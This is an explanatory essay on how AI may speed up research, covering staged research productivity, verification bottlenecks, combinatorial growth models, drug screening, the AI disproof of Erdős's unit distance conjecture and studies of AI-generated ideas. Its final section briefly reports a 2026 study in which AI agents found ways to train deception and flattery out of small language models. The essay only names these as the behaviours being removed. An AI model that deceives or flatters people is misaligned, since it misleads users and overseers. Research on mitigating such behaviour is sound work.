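Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, a talk that draws on joint work with Agrawal and McHale, divides research into four stages. Researchers choose a question, think of an idea that might answer it, turn the idea into a specific design, and test the design. For a drug, these stages mean choosing a disease target, a way of acting on it, a particular molecule, and then running clinical trials. Each stage has its own productivity, and the productivity of research as a whole, ω (omega), is their product:

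ω = α × β × γ × δ

Here α stands for questions, β for ideas, γ for designs and δ for tests. Oettl thinks AI currently helps most with designs, because software can search huge numbers of them when the goal is clear and there is enough data. In drug discovery, this has moved the bottleneck to clinical trials, which take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug. In chip design, AI lays out circuits in hours instead of months, but engineers still have to decide what the chip is for and find out whether a factory can make it reliably.

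Oettl concludes that a bottleneck at any stage constrains the whole process. That is a sensible reading of the examples, but the formula doesn't imply it. If γ rises a hundredfold, so does ω, however slow the tests are. Bottlenecks appear when we add up the time each stage takes. Suppose it takes one year to come up with an idea and nine years to test it. Even if ideas came instantly, the total would fall only from ten years to nine.

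| Change | Research productivity if the stages multiply | Total time if the stage times add up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 years |
| Ideas 2 times as fast | 2 | 9.5 years |
| Ideas 100 times as fast | 100 | 9.01 years |
| Tests 2 times as fast | 2 | 5.5 years |
| Tests 10 times as fast | 10 | 1.9 years |

Improvements in the quality of ideas do multiply useful results. If a laboratory can run 100 tests a year and the share of designs that work doubles, it gets twice as many useful results without testing any faster. Better candidates can therefore help much more than getting the same candidates sooner, so it matters how well researchers can choose what to test.

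Adding up the times can also overstate the limit, because people can run many nine-year tests side by side and finish some every year. The number of useful ideas then depends on how many tests they can run at once, and generating candidates faster only lengthens the queue. But running tests in parallel doesn't help when each invention depends on the result of the last, so five such inventions in a row would need 45 years of testing. Recombinant growth relies on chains like this, because an idea has to work before people can build on it.

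The whole cycle can be very fast when testing needs no physical step. Oettl points out that AI systems can take software through all four stages thousands of times entirely on a computer, although experiments on AI itself can use a lot of computing power.

### Checking and understanding results

Mathematicians don't need physical tests, so their field gives some idea of what else limits research. In *Terence Tao*, a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the mathematician said that AI had made it possible to generate ideas with almost no effort. He thought the bottleneck was now verifying and evaluating them. People can reach a consensus about one paper in a few years, but they have no way to do so for a thousand new papers a day.

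Tao used Johannes Kepler's work to show that ideas were never enough. Kepler at first believed that the five regular solids, nested between the orbits of the six known planets, set the distances between them. He needed Tycho Brahe's observations, which were ten times more precise than any earlier ones, to find that this theory was off by about 10%. After years more work on the same data, he discovered that the orbits were ellipses.

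A simple accuracy test can also reject a good idea. Copernicus's Sun-centered model was less accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centered one, which astronomers had been adjusting for more than a thousand years. Tao doubts that anyone can grade a scientific idea in isolation, since its value depends partly on what people later do with it. Judging an idea's value is harder to speed up than checking a calculation.

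Scientific journals rely on volunteers for much of this work. Tao said that many journals were reporting a flood of AI-generated submissions and that human reviewers were already overwhelmed. Oettl cites a study of 41 million natural science papers by Hao and co-authors, which found that scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't, but that the range of topics narrowed by 4.6% and follow-on engagement between scientists fell by 22%. This doesn't show that AI tripled anyone's output, because productive scientists may be more likely to adopt it. But more papers on fewer topics would worsen the crowding that Chu and Evans describe.

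Mathematicians can automate some of the checking. Nicholson (2026), in *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics*, reports that Tao warns AI can write polished arguments that hide a weak step. Tao's remedy is software such as Lean, which checks a proof line by line. But someone has to write the proof in a formal language, and most mathematicians still write in ordinary prose with equations.

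By July, in a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao was putting more weight on what happens after a proof is checked. According to the Simons Foundation's summary, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), he said AI is already fairly good at producing and verifying proofs, but mathematicians can end up with a correct 100,000-line proof that nobody understands, including the people who asked for it. Someone still has to explain the proof, other mathematicians have to find it worth using, and it eventually has to reach the textbooks, because engineers and physicists learn their mathematics there rather than from the latest journals.

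AI systems may well build on proofs that no person understands, in which case human understanding would limit mathematics less than Tao suggests. But Tao also attributes much of AI's success in mathematics to the clear definitions and mature theories that people spent centuries putting into textbooks. If he is right, a large collection of unexplained proofs might be less useful to AI systems too, unless the systems also learn to explain and organize them.

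### Are good ideas becoming scarce?

Slow progress could also be due to fishing out, where the easiest ideas are found first, rather than slow processing. The best-known evidence is from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, the 2017 version of the paper estimates that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold.

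Research productivity here means percentage growth per researcher. If 23 times as many researchers produce the same percentage growth, productivity falls 23-fold, which accounts for most of the decline. Slower growth accounts for the rest, a factor of less than two. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

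The pattern is widespread but not universal. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, describes similar results for German and Chinese firms and for machine learning, where about ten times as many researchers produced no faster progress. Wheat and cotton are partial exceptions, since their yields grew steadily for long periods with roughly constant research. Clancy also considers whether the measures overstate the decline by missing other goals of research, such as drought resistance in crops, but this is unlikely to explain all of it. To explain the whole decline in chip research since 1970, the share aimed at fitting in more transistors would need to have fallen from 100% to about 5%.

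So exponential progress probably takes more and more effort, but we can't tell why from these figures. Research productivity would fall if good combinations were running out, or if there were as many as ever but researchers needed longer training and bigger trials to make each one work.

A later paper, Ekerdt and Wu's *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (2024), instead attributes a substantial part of the decline to the growth of the research workforce, which brought in less able people on average. This effect would end once the workforce stopped growing. If so, processing capacity has also grown less than the number of researchers has.

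Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years. They found that firms now produce more patents for each unit of research input, and that firms with faster growth in patenting still tend to have faster productivity growth. The growth that patents don't account for has declined. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since firms may patent smaller advances than they used to. But if smaller advances fully explained the rise in patents per unit of research input, we would expect the link between patents and growth to have weakened, and Fort and colleagues find that it has held fairly steady.

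If they are right, the problem lies mostly outside research itself. EIG lists possible causes, including a slower spread of ideas from leading firms to other firms, fewer startups as the labor force grows more slowly, and large companies using political connections to hold back competitors. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. Automated researchers would not remove these obstacles just by producing more ideas.

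### Valuable combinations that nobody has tried

If processing is the main limit, there should be valuable combinations that nobody has tried. In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found a candidate by reading two sets of medical papers that hardly referred to each other. One set showed that fish oil makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump. The other showed that people with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers and toes lose circulation in the cold, tend to have unusually viscous blood and sticky platelets. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help them. In a small controlled trial published in 1989, it delayed attacks in people with the primary form of the disease, but not in those whose symptoms came from another illness.

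Everything Swanson needed was already in print, and the only thing missing was someone who had read both sets of papers. This is the limit Benjamin Jones describes. But we can't infer from one successful case how many more there are.

The problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős are better evidence, because people have searched them systematically. Tao told Patel that AI had helped solve about 50 of the roughly 1,100 problems. Almost all of those 50 had received very little attention, and a typical solution combined an obscure technique with a result already in the literature. So there was a backlog of useful combinations that people had not got around to trying.

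However, the easy part ran out quickly. Solutions by AI alone came in for about a month and then stopped, even though three groups had run AI systems on every problem. In systematic trials, the success rate on each problem was about 1% or 2%. Models have become much better at mathematics since then, so that rate is out of date. Still, the episode suggests that both explanations can be true in turn. A new method first yields what earlier researchers overlooked, and then progress slows until the method improves or someone finds a new ingredient.

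If good ideas are running out, the success rate should fall quickly as researchers try more of them. A low rate isn't enough evidence by itself. Suppose researchers in a field run 1,000 trials a year and 20 succeed. If they double the number of trials and get nearly 40 successes, processing capacity was holding them back. If they get 22, good candidates were scarce. The comparison is never exact, because researchers try the most promising candidates first, so the second thousand would do somewhat worse in any case.

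Insilico has nominated 31 candidate drugs, of which 13 have clearance for human trials and one, rentosertib, has reached Phase 3. The others seem to be waiting for testing, but nobody will know how many are worth having until someone runs the trials.

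## How much does it help to predict which combinations will work?

Accurate predictions help researchers who can test only a few combinations choose which ones to test. Whether better predictions keep raising the returns to research depends on whether prediction can keep up as the number of possible combinations grows. Agrawal and colleagues built their 2019 growth model around this problem.

In the model, a researcher can know A^φ of the A existing ideas, where φ is between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5, a researcher can know 10 ideas out of 100 or 20 out of 400, so the share falls from 10% to 5% as knowledge accumulates. This is the burden of knowledge that Benjamin Jones describes. The ideas a researcher knows allow 2^(A^φ) combinations, which is 1,024 for 10 ideas and about a million for 20.

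Most of these combinations are useless, and people have already found many of the useful ones. The number of discoveries per researcher is

((2^(A^φ))^θ − 1)/θ

where θ (theta, unrelated to the θ in Tsur and Zemel's production function) measures how well researchers can find useful combinations among all the possible ones. At θ = 1, discoveries rise in step with combinations. At θ = 0.2, doubling an already large number of combinations raises discoveries by about 15%. As θ approaches zero, the formula approaches ln(2)·A^φ, so discoveries rise only in proportion to the ideas within reach. Multiplying this by L^λ and a constant gives the standard idea production function.

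AI could raise either parameter. Search tools raise φ by giving researchers access to more of the literature. BenchSci's software, for example, goes through millions of papers and extracts reports of which antibodies work in experiments. Prediction tools raise θ. Atomwise's software predicts which molecules might make good drugs, and Deep Genomics' predicts what happens in a cell when its DNA changes.

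The table shows discoveries per researcher at φ = 0.5, with the constant set to 1. The percentages compare them with the existing stock.

| Ideas in stock | Ideas within reach | Discoveries at θ = 0 | Discoveries at θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6.9 (6.9%) | 15 (15%) |
| 400 | 20 | 13.9 (3.5%) | 75 (18.75%) |

In both columns, a researcher makes more discoveries when there are more ideas, which is the weak version of rising returns. Only the last column shows the strong version, in which the percentage also rises.

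The two kinds of AI tool also reinforce each other. With 100 ideas, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases discoveries by 58% if θ is zero, but by 167% if θ is 0.2. Teamwork also helps more when θ is higher. Two researchers who know different sets of 10 ideas can combine 20 if they work together. This doesn't change their total discoveries if θ is zero, but raises them from 30 to 75 if θ is 0.2.

### Does θ have to fall to zero?

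The growth rate in the last column would keep rising forever if θ stayed at 0.2. Agrawal and colleagues prevent this by assuming that θ falls toward zero as the stock grows. A new AI system can then raise growth for a while, but only a higher φ changes the long-run rate. For example, if λ is 1 and the population grows by 1% a year, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts long-run growth from 2% to 2.5%.

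They give two reasons for the assumption. The first is that the number of combinations grows so fast that complexity will eventually overwhelm any method of discovery. The second is that unlimited growth rates are inconsistent with any reasonable growth model or actual economy. They offer no measurements to support the first reason, which is an empirical claim. The second is a good reason to think that something must interrupt explosive growth, but it needn't be a failure of prediction. Growth could also stop accelerating because researchers can't run enough tests, even if they are still good at choosing which ones to run.

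The same economists, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, are more open about this in a later paper, *AI in Science* (2026). They reuse the formula, again take the parameter to zero, and call their assumptions strong and the resulting model tractable. They write that explosive growth is "trivial to produce" in models of combinatorial search and that they rule it out "as a disciplining device", so the assumption is mostly a modeling convenience.

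In the 2026 version, a research team can draw on all A ideas instead of A^φ, so the exponent in the idea production function becomes 1. A fixed number of researchers then produces steady exponential growth, and software that permanently doubles the share of tested designs that work also permanently doubles the growth rate. In the 2019 version, once θ has fallen to zero, doubling the discoveries each researcher makes from a given stock of ideas would raise growth only temporarily. The difference comes from how the economists simplified the model, not from anything they learned about AI in between.

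The 2019 argument also has a mathematical problem. The formula converges to the standard one only if θ falls to zero fast enough, but Agrawal and colleagues write that it converges if θ falls to zero. The formula depends on θ multiplied by A^φ, and this product can keep growing while θ shrinks. The next table shows discoveries per researcher as a percentage of the stock, again with φ = 0.5. In the last three columns, θ starts at 0.2.

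| Ideas in stock | θ = 0 | θ falls in proportion to 1/√A | θ falls in proportion to 1/A^(1/4) | θ stays at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 400 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 18.75% |
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 12.5% | 52,429% |
| 1 million | 0.07% | 0.15% | 5,243% | 8 × 10^56% |

In the fourth column θ falls from 0.2 to 0.02, and growth still explodes. To prevent this when φ is 0.5, θ has to halve roughly every time the stock of ideas quadruples. The claim that θ keeps falling this fast is much stronger than the claim that complexity eventually limits growth, and it would be harder to defend if people kept improving their prediction tools as the stock grew.

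### What evidence is there about θ?

The record of slowing growth doesn't rule out a constant, positive θ, because growth can slow at first even then. At θ = 0.2, the growth rate falls until there are about 132 ideas and then rises. At θ = 0.01, the turning point comes at about 53,000 ideas. Before the turning point, an economy would look as if it were running out of ideas.

Teng's data on anti-allergic drugs are more informative. A firm that knew twice as many chemical groups as another patented about twice as many drugs. If the known groups stand for the ideas within reach, the formula gives this result at θ = 0. At θ = 0.05, a firm with 46 groups would patent about three times as many drugs as one with 23 groups, and at θ = 0.2 about 25 times as many. So θ seems to have been very close to zero in that industry.

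This is only a rough test. The average drug contained about five groups, so firms weren't choosing among all possible subsets, and we can't tell from patents which drugs were useful. The data also end in 2010. They suggest that chemists without modern AI gained little from the rapid growth in possible combinations, but they can't show how much more chemists might gain with better prediction tools.

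### Choosing which tests to run

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl dropped combinations of ideas in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2023) and instead modeled the search for a good design, such as a molecule that binds to a particular protein. They thought this was closer to how scientists used AI.

Metal-organic frameworks, a family of porous crystals, show the difference between finding a new combination of ideas and choosing among the designs it makes possible. The chemist Richard Robson combined the structure of diamond with the attraction between ions and molecules, and predicted that metal ions and suitable molecules would arrange themselves into a regular crystal full of cavities. This new combination of ideas opened up a vast number of possible crystals, and choosing among them is a design problem. A model of that search can show how much prediction helps to exploit Robson's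 idea, but not how often someone has an idea like it.

In the 2023 model, software gives each design a probability of success, and researchers test the designs from most to least promising. They stop when one works, or when the next design's probability of success, multiplied by the value of a success, is less than the cost of testing it. Prediction is possible because similar designs tend to have related results, a pattern that Jones's recipe model rules out. Agrawal and colleagues call Jones's model ingenious but object that it depends on people evaluating every possibility.

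Suppose there are 100 designs, of which one works on average, and each test costs 5% of what a success is worth. The table compares three levels of prediction, assuming that each design works or fails independently of the others.

| Prediction | Designs worth testing | Chance of a success | Average number of tests | Expected profit, as a share of a success's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: every design has a 1% chance | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
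| Moderate: 10 designs have a 6% chance each | 10 | 46% | 7.7 | 8% |
| Good: 3 designs have a 25% chance each | 3 | 58% | 2.3 | 46% |

Better prediction can increase or reduce the number of tests worth running. Without predictions, no design is worth testing. Moderately accurate predictions make ten designs worth testing, while good ones narrow the list to three and still raise the chance of success.

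When tests are slow, researchers may have to run them side by side and pay for all of them, even if the first would have succeeded. With moderately accurate predictions, only three of the ten designs would then be worth testing, and the chance of success would fall from 46% to 17%. Agrawal and colleagues expect research to settle into either slow tests run in batches or fast tests run one after another. They think the second may be better for society, but reaching it can require investing in prediction and laboratory equipment at the same time. In a "self-driving lab", software chooses an experiment, a robot runs it, and the result improves the next prediction. Researchers may also test a design that is unlikely to work because they expect to learn a lot from the result.

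Agrawal and colleagues also argue that prediction and testing capacity are complements, meaning that progress in one makes investing in the other more worthwhile. In the example, this is true only up to a point. Without predictions, nobody runs any tests, so making them slightly cheaper saves nothing. With moderate predictions, researchers run 7.7 tests on average and save money on each, but with good predictions they run only 2.3. Very good prediction can therefore reduce the value of cheaper testing within a single search, although it also makes more searches worth starting.

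### When a better test beats a bigger search

The 2023 model assumes that a design works if it passes its test. In drug research, early tests are only predictions, because a molecule that does well in a dish or a mouse may fail in people. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, argue that unreliable early tests are a large part of why drugs became so expensive to develop. The number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold between the 1980s and 1990s, and testing collections of compounds against a protein has become ten times cheaper since the mid-1990s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

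Scannell and Bosley use *predictive validity* to mean the correlation between a drug's score on an early test and its performance in patients. They find that when good candidates are rare, raising predictive validity by 0.1 can matter more than screening ten times as many candidates, and sometimes more than screening a hundred times as many.

A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose scores and true quality both follow a normal distribution, and researchers pick the candidate with the highest score. On average, its true quality equals that score multiplied by the correlation between scores and true quality. The table gives the result in standard deviations above the average candidate.

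| Candidates screened | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 100,000 | 2.19 | 2.63 |
| 1 million | 2.43 | 2.92 |

Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 helps about as much as screening ten times as many candidates when there are 1,000 to start with, and roughly 200 times as many when there are a million. This is because of the thin tail that also slows progress in Jones's model. Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates improves the best score by less than the previous one, while the outcome improves in proportion to the correlation. The exact numbers depend on assuming a normal distribution, but Scannell and Bosley often got similar results with other distributions.

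Scannell, Bosley and colleagues give a historical example in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*. Around 1930, researchers looked for antibacterial drugs by testing a few hundred compounds on infected animals. They had more success than companies that screened about 10 million compounds against isolated bacterial targets in the late 1990s and early 2000s. This fits the theory, but fishing out could explain it too, since the earlier researchers had the first chance at the easy drugs.

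Scannell and Bosley propose a version of fishing out in which good tests, rather than good drugs, become scarce. Good laboratory models of stomach acid led to safe and effective drugs, which eventually became cheap generics and left little reason to look for more. Cancer cell lines predicted patients' responses poorly, so cancer remained unsolved and researchers kept using the cell lines. On this account, the tests still in use get worse on average even as the technology improves. Inventing better tests can reverse the decline. For example, drugs that attack the hepatitis C virus directly became practical to develop only after scientists found a way to make the virus's genetic material copy itself reliably in cell cultures.

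AI software that perfectly predicts the result of a laboratory test is no better than the test itself at predicting how a drug will work in patients. To do better, it has to learn from data closer to the final outcome, which are scarce. Scannell and colleagues note that it would take hundreds of drugs to tell with confidence whether a test's correlation with outcomes in patients is 0.5 or 0.7. Researchers also never find out how most rejected candidates would have performed in people, so they can't easily check how many good ones they missed.

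### Evidence from materials and drugs

Prediction has worked best where researchers have plenty of data and a clear goal. The leading example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Scientists already knew the shapes of many proteins, so the system could learn from those examples.

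GNoME, another Google DeepMind system, assessed the stability of more than two million possible crystal structures and judged 380,000 stable (Agrawal and colleagues, 2026). Ruling out about five in six saves a great deal of expensive simulation. But a laboratory making one crystal a day would need more than a thousand years to make all 380,000. A stable crystal can also be impractical to manufacture or have no valuable use, so the number of candidates doesn't measure how much GNoME has increased the supply of useful materials.

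A search for materials that remove carbon dioxide from the air shows how the next step can go wrong. Scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum chemistry simulations to build a model for screening metal-organic frameworks. Critics said the candidates it identified had problems binding carbon dioxide, and one wished the team had "computed a bit less and thought a bit more". A.J. Medford, one of the scientists involved, replied that they had set out to try better techniques and find new questions, not to identify new materials conclusively. That is a fair defense of the research, but it means the project is not evidence that prediction has produced useful materials. If the critics are right, the model's predictions aren't valid, and more simulations of the same kind wouldn't fix that.

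For drugs, the most relevant figure is the share of AI-selected candidates that help patients, since Oettl places the remaining bottleneck in clinical trials. Early trials mainly test safety, and a well-designed molecule can pass them even if it acts on the wrong target. Success there would show that AI designs better molecules, but not that it chooses better targets. Companies may also use AI on easier diseases or better-understood proteins, which would raise their success rate even if prediction had not improved.

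Small numbers make the comparison even harder. Insilico, the company behind rentosertib, has clearance to test 13 of its candidates in people. If one in ten such drugs is normally approved, the chance of getting one to three approvals from 13 candidates is 71%. If AI doubled the approval rate, that chance would be 69%. So one company's results could easily fail to reveal a doubling of the success rate, even though it would matter enormously to the industry.

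## How well do AI systems combine ideas and judge the results?

Language models have read far more than any person could, so they ought to be good at spotting useful combinations that people have missed. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked a scientist why models with nearly all of human knowledge in memory hadn't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice, say, that two facts about a symptom pointed to a cure. Don Swanson connected fish oil with Raynaud's disease in much this way.

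The pseudonymous writer Gwern suggests in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025) that models lack something like human daydreaming. People keep thinking when they have no task, and sometimes they have an idea unrelated to their work. A chatbot computes only when prompted, and it doesn't normally learn from its output. Gwern proposes a background loop in which software picks two facts at random from a database, one model looks for a non-obvious link between them, and a second model, the critic, scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Good results go into the database, where later rounds can combine them with other facts. Gwern argues that pairs are enough, because a combination of three can form in two steps if one of its pairs is interesting enough to store.

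Gwern roughly estimates that such a loop would cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use, but also suggests that a single task might cost 100 times as much. Neither budget would cover an exhaustive search, because a million facts form about 500 billion pairs and each new fact adds another million. Computing power therefore limits how many pairs the loop can test, just as land limits how many crosses Weitzman's wheat breeders can test.

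The loop also needs a very good critic. Suppose one pair in a million is valuable, and the critic recognizes every valuable pair but also wrongly approves 1% of the others. It would approve about 10,000 bad ideas for each good one, and the loop would use them all in later combinations. Gwern assumes that recognizing a good idea is easier than having one, just as it's easier to laugh at a pun than to make one. This is less obvious for research proposals than for puns or proofs.

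### Did the unit distance proof join distant fields?

Mathematical results have since made Patel's premise out of date. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved a famous conjecture about distances between points. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 such pairs, and a simple square grid gives about 2n. By choosing the scale of the grid carefully, Erdős got about n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The extra exponent, C/log log n, shrinks toward zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the extra exponent would shrink toward zero for any arrangement. The model found arrangements for which it does not, and the mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that it can stay at 0.014.

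The proof solves a problem in geometry with tools from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems larger than the ordinary integers. The nine mathematicians who checked and simplified the proof describe a smaller step than the distance between these fields suggests. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains that Erdős's grid was already based on a number system, in which each point is a number of the form a + bi. The model replaced this system with an infinite sequence of richer ones. Number theorists knew that such sequences exist, and others had already used them to construct error-correcting codes and to pack spheres densely. One of the nine, Thomas Bloom (not the economist Nicholas Bloom), calls the construction a natural, though far from trivial, generalization of Erdős's own.

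People had still missed it for 80 years. According to Noga Alon, every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had probably thought about the problem, so it wasn't neglected like most of the Erdős problems that AI had solved before. But nearly everyone believed the conjecture and tried to prove it. Thomas Bloom says a person would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, be willing to try to disprove it, have faith that other number systems were worth exploring, and know enough of the relevant theory. Only the last requirement is knowledge of the ideas to be combined, while the others concern how people spend their time. The AI could put effort into an approach that most experts thought would fail.

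Melanie Matchett Wood makes the same point more strongly. She believes that if someone had gathered these experts a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the one the AI found. But nobody had a reason to gather them. She also warns that one success doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong.

Sawin explains why even an expert who tried other number systems might have given up. The obvious approach is to pick one richer system and let the set of points grow. This gives Erdős's old bound whichever system one picks, so nothing suggests that the choice matters. The model instead limited the size of the numbers and made the system more and more complex. A search that kept only changes that helped immediately would have stopped before reaching this idea. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly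 looked for a counterexample and thought of making the systems more complex, but found the prospect daunting.

The discovery process also had little in common with Gwern's loop. The model worked on a precise question whose answer mathematicians could check, rather than linking random facts. In its recorded intermediate reasoning, it tried ideas from many parts of mathematics, mostly in search of a counterexample, and dropped them quickly until one looked promising.

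People soon built on the new combination. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Thomas Bloom, Sawin and their colleagues used similar techniques to solve another open problem, the sum-product conjecture, which Erdős had posed in the 1970s. Recombinant growth depends on new combinations being reused in this way.

### Crossing existing methods

Measuring how often combining ideas works takes many combinations and a common way to score them. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes such an experiment at Google. The system, ERA, uses a language model to rewrite a scientific program, runs and scores the new version, and chooses which version to rewrite next. It keeps the old versions so that it can return to one when a series of changes stops helping. In nine of ten comparisons, this search beat taking the best of many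 separate attempts by the same model.

One task was to merge measurements of gene activity in single cells from different laboratories. A good method removes differences caused by the labs and keeps those caused by biology. Aygün and colleagues took 11 methods that ERA had coded and formed all 55 possible pairs. For each pair, a language model compared the two programs, and ERA then tried to write a hybrid with the best parts of both. The researchers scored the hybrids on a public benchmark with 13 measures and six datasets, none of which ERA had used in its search.

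They did the same with eight models that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions. Here the score rewarded accurate forecasts with realistic estimates of uncertainty, over three weeks of data that ERA had not used to choose its programs. The results cover hybrids from 26 of the 28 possible pairs.

| | Single-cell methods | COVID-19 forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrids that beat both parents | 24 of 55 (44%) | 11 of 26 (42%) |
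| Hybrids that beat the human benchmark | 29 of 55 (53%) | 10 of 26 (38%) |
| Uncrossed methods that beat the human benchmark | 6 of 11 (55%) | 1 of 8 (13%) |

The human benchmark is the best published method on the single-cell leaderboard and, for COVID-19, the official forecast that combines forecasts from many expert teams.

The single-cell hybrids beat both parents 44% of the time and failed to beat either 16% of the time. If a hybrid's score were a random draw from the same distribution as its parents' scores, each outcome would happen a third of the time. So combining methods seems to have helped, but not dramatically. Some of the gain may come from extra searching, because ERA ran a new search for each hybrid after the parents' searches had finished.

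The clearest evidence that a combination helped came from a search in which ERA had not been asked to combine methods. ERA was improving a single-cell method called BBKNN, and on the 429th attempt it added a correction step from an older method, ComBat. The finished program scored 14% higher than the best published method. When Aygün and colleagues changed this step by hand in both ERA's program and the published version of BBKNN, they found it critical to improving either one.

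Combining proven methods also worked better than inventing new ones. Two other Google AI systems proposed 21 new ideas for the single-cell task, and ERA coded them. Five of them beat the leaderboard, compared with more than half of the hybrids. In the COVID-19 task, the best hybrids combined different kinds of model, such as one based on how diseases spread and one based on recent statistical trends.

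Aygün and colleagues made only one generation of hybrids, but in recombinant growth each generation supplies ingredients for the next. The 55 searches took about seven hours each, or 16 days if run one after another. Crossing all 66 old and new methods would take 2,090 more searches, or about 20 months. The generation after that would need more than two million searches. Running searches in parallel would help, but ERA would soon have to predict which pairs were worth trying, and the experiment didn't test whether it can.

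### Research ideas before and after experiments

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well people or AI systems can tell in advance which new ideas will work, using ideas for research on language models. In an earlier study, experts had rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, without knowing which were which. For the follow-up, 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, spending an average of 103 hours on it. Other experts then reviewed the results, again without knowing whether each idea came from a person or an AI system. The table shows the average scores out of 10.

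| | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas had a clear lead until people tried them, then ended up slightly behind. With only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance. Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the drop, since reviewers found both groups of projects about equally faithful to the original ideas and equally well coded.

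The way the AI system selected its ideas may be part of the explanation. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system generated 4,000 rough ideas for each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Choosing the most impressive of thousands of ideas favors those that look better than they are. Human ideas picked this way would probably also have disappointed. Scannell and Bosley describe the same problem in drug screening.

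Si and colleagues also found that experts' scores for ideas before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases. AI ideas that were rated more exciting as proposals even tended to be rated less exciting after execution. Reviewers who saw only a proposal had to guess how the experiments would go.

The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can propose. The finding that ideas are hard to judge in advance is less likely to be out of date, because the human experts also found it hard.

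### Testing ideas and judging proposals

Two studies from August 2026 show how much researchers' success depends on whether they can test their ideas easily. Both involved Anthropic and concerned AI safety research. In the first, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to train unwanted behavior, such as deception or flattery, out of small language models. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours and shared their results on a forum. They could try a method in about half an hour and score it on existing benchmarks.

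For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas, and submitted 30 in total. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, which took the agents an average of 6.4 hours. The agents' methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had never seen, so the agents hadn't just learned to pass particular tests.

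The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. With 150 AI methods and about four human ideas per problem, the agents would win about 97% of the time even if every entry had the same chance, and they would win on all seven problems more than 80% of the time. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved the target behavior and preserved the model's other abilities. The study therefore shows that agents can find good methods by testing many of them, but not that their average idea is better than a researcher's.

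Average ideas may be enough for growth. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour. When tests are fast and the score is reliable, cheap agents with average ideas can outperform a few people with better ones. Starting from a human idea didn't improve the agents' results in a comparison of 30 runs with one and 30 without.

The agents also seemed to benefit from a larger stock of ideas. On one problem, removing the shared forum cut the agents' score from 23.3% to 17.1% of the possible improvement. In a separate comparison, leaving out an initial survey of earlier research cut it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences could be partly luck.

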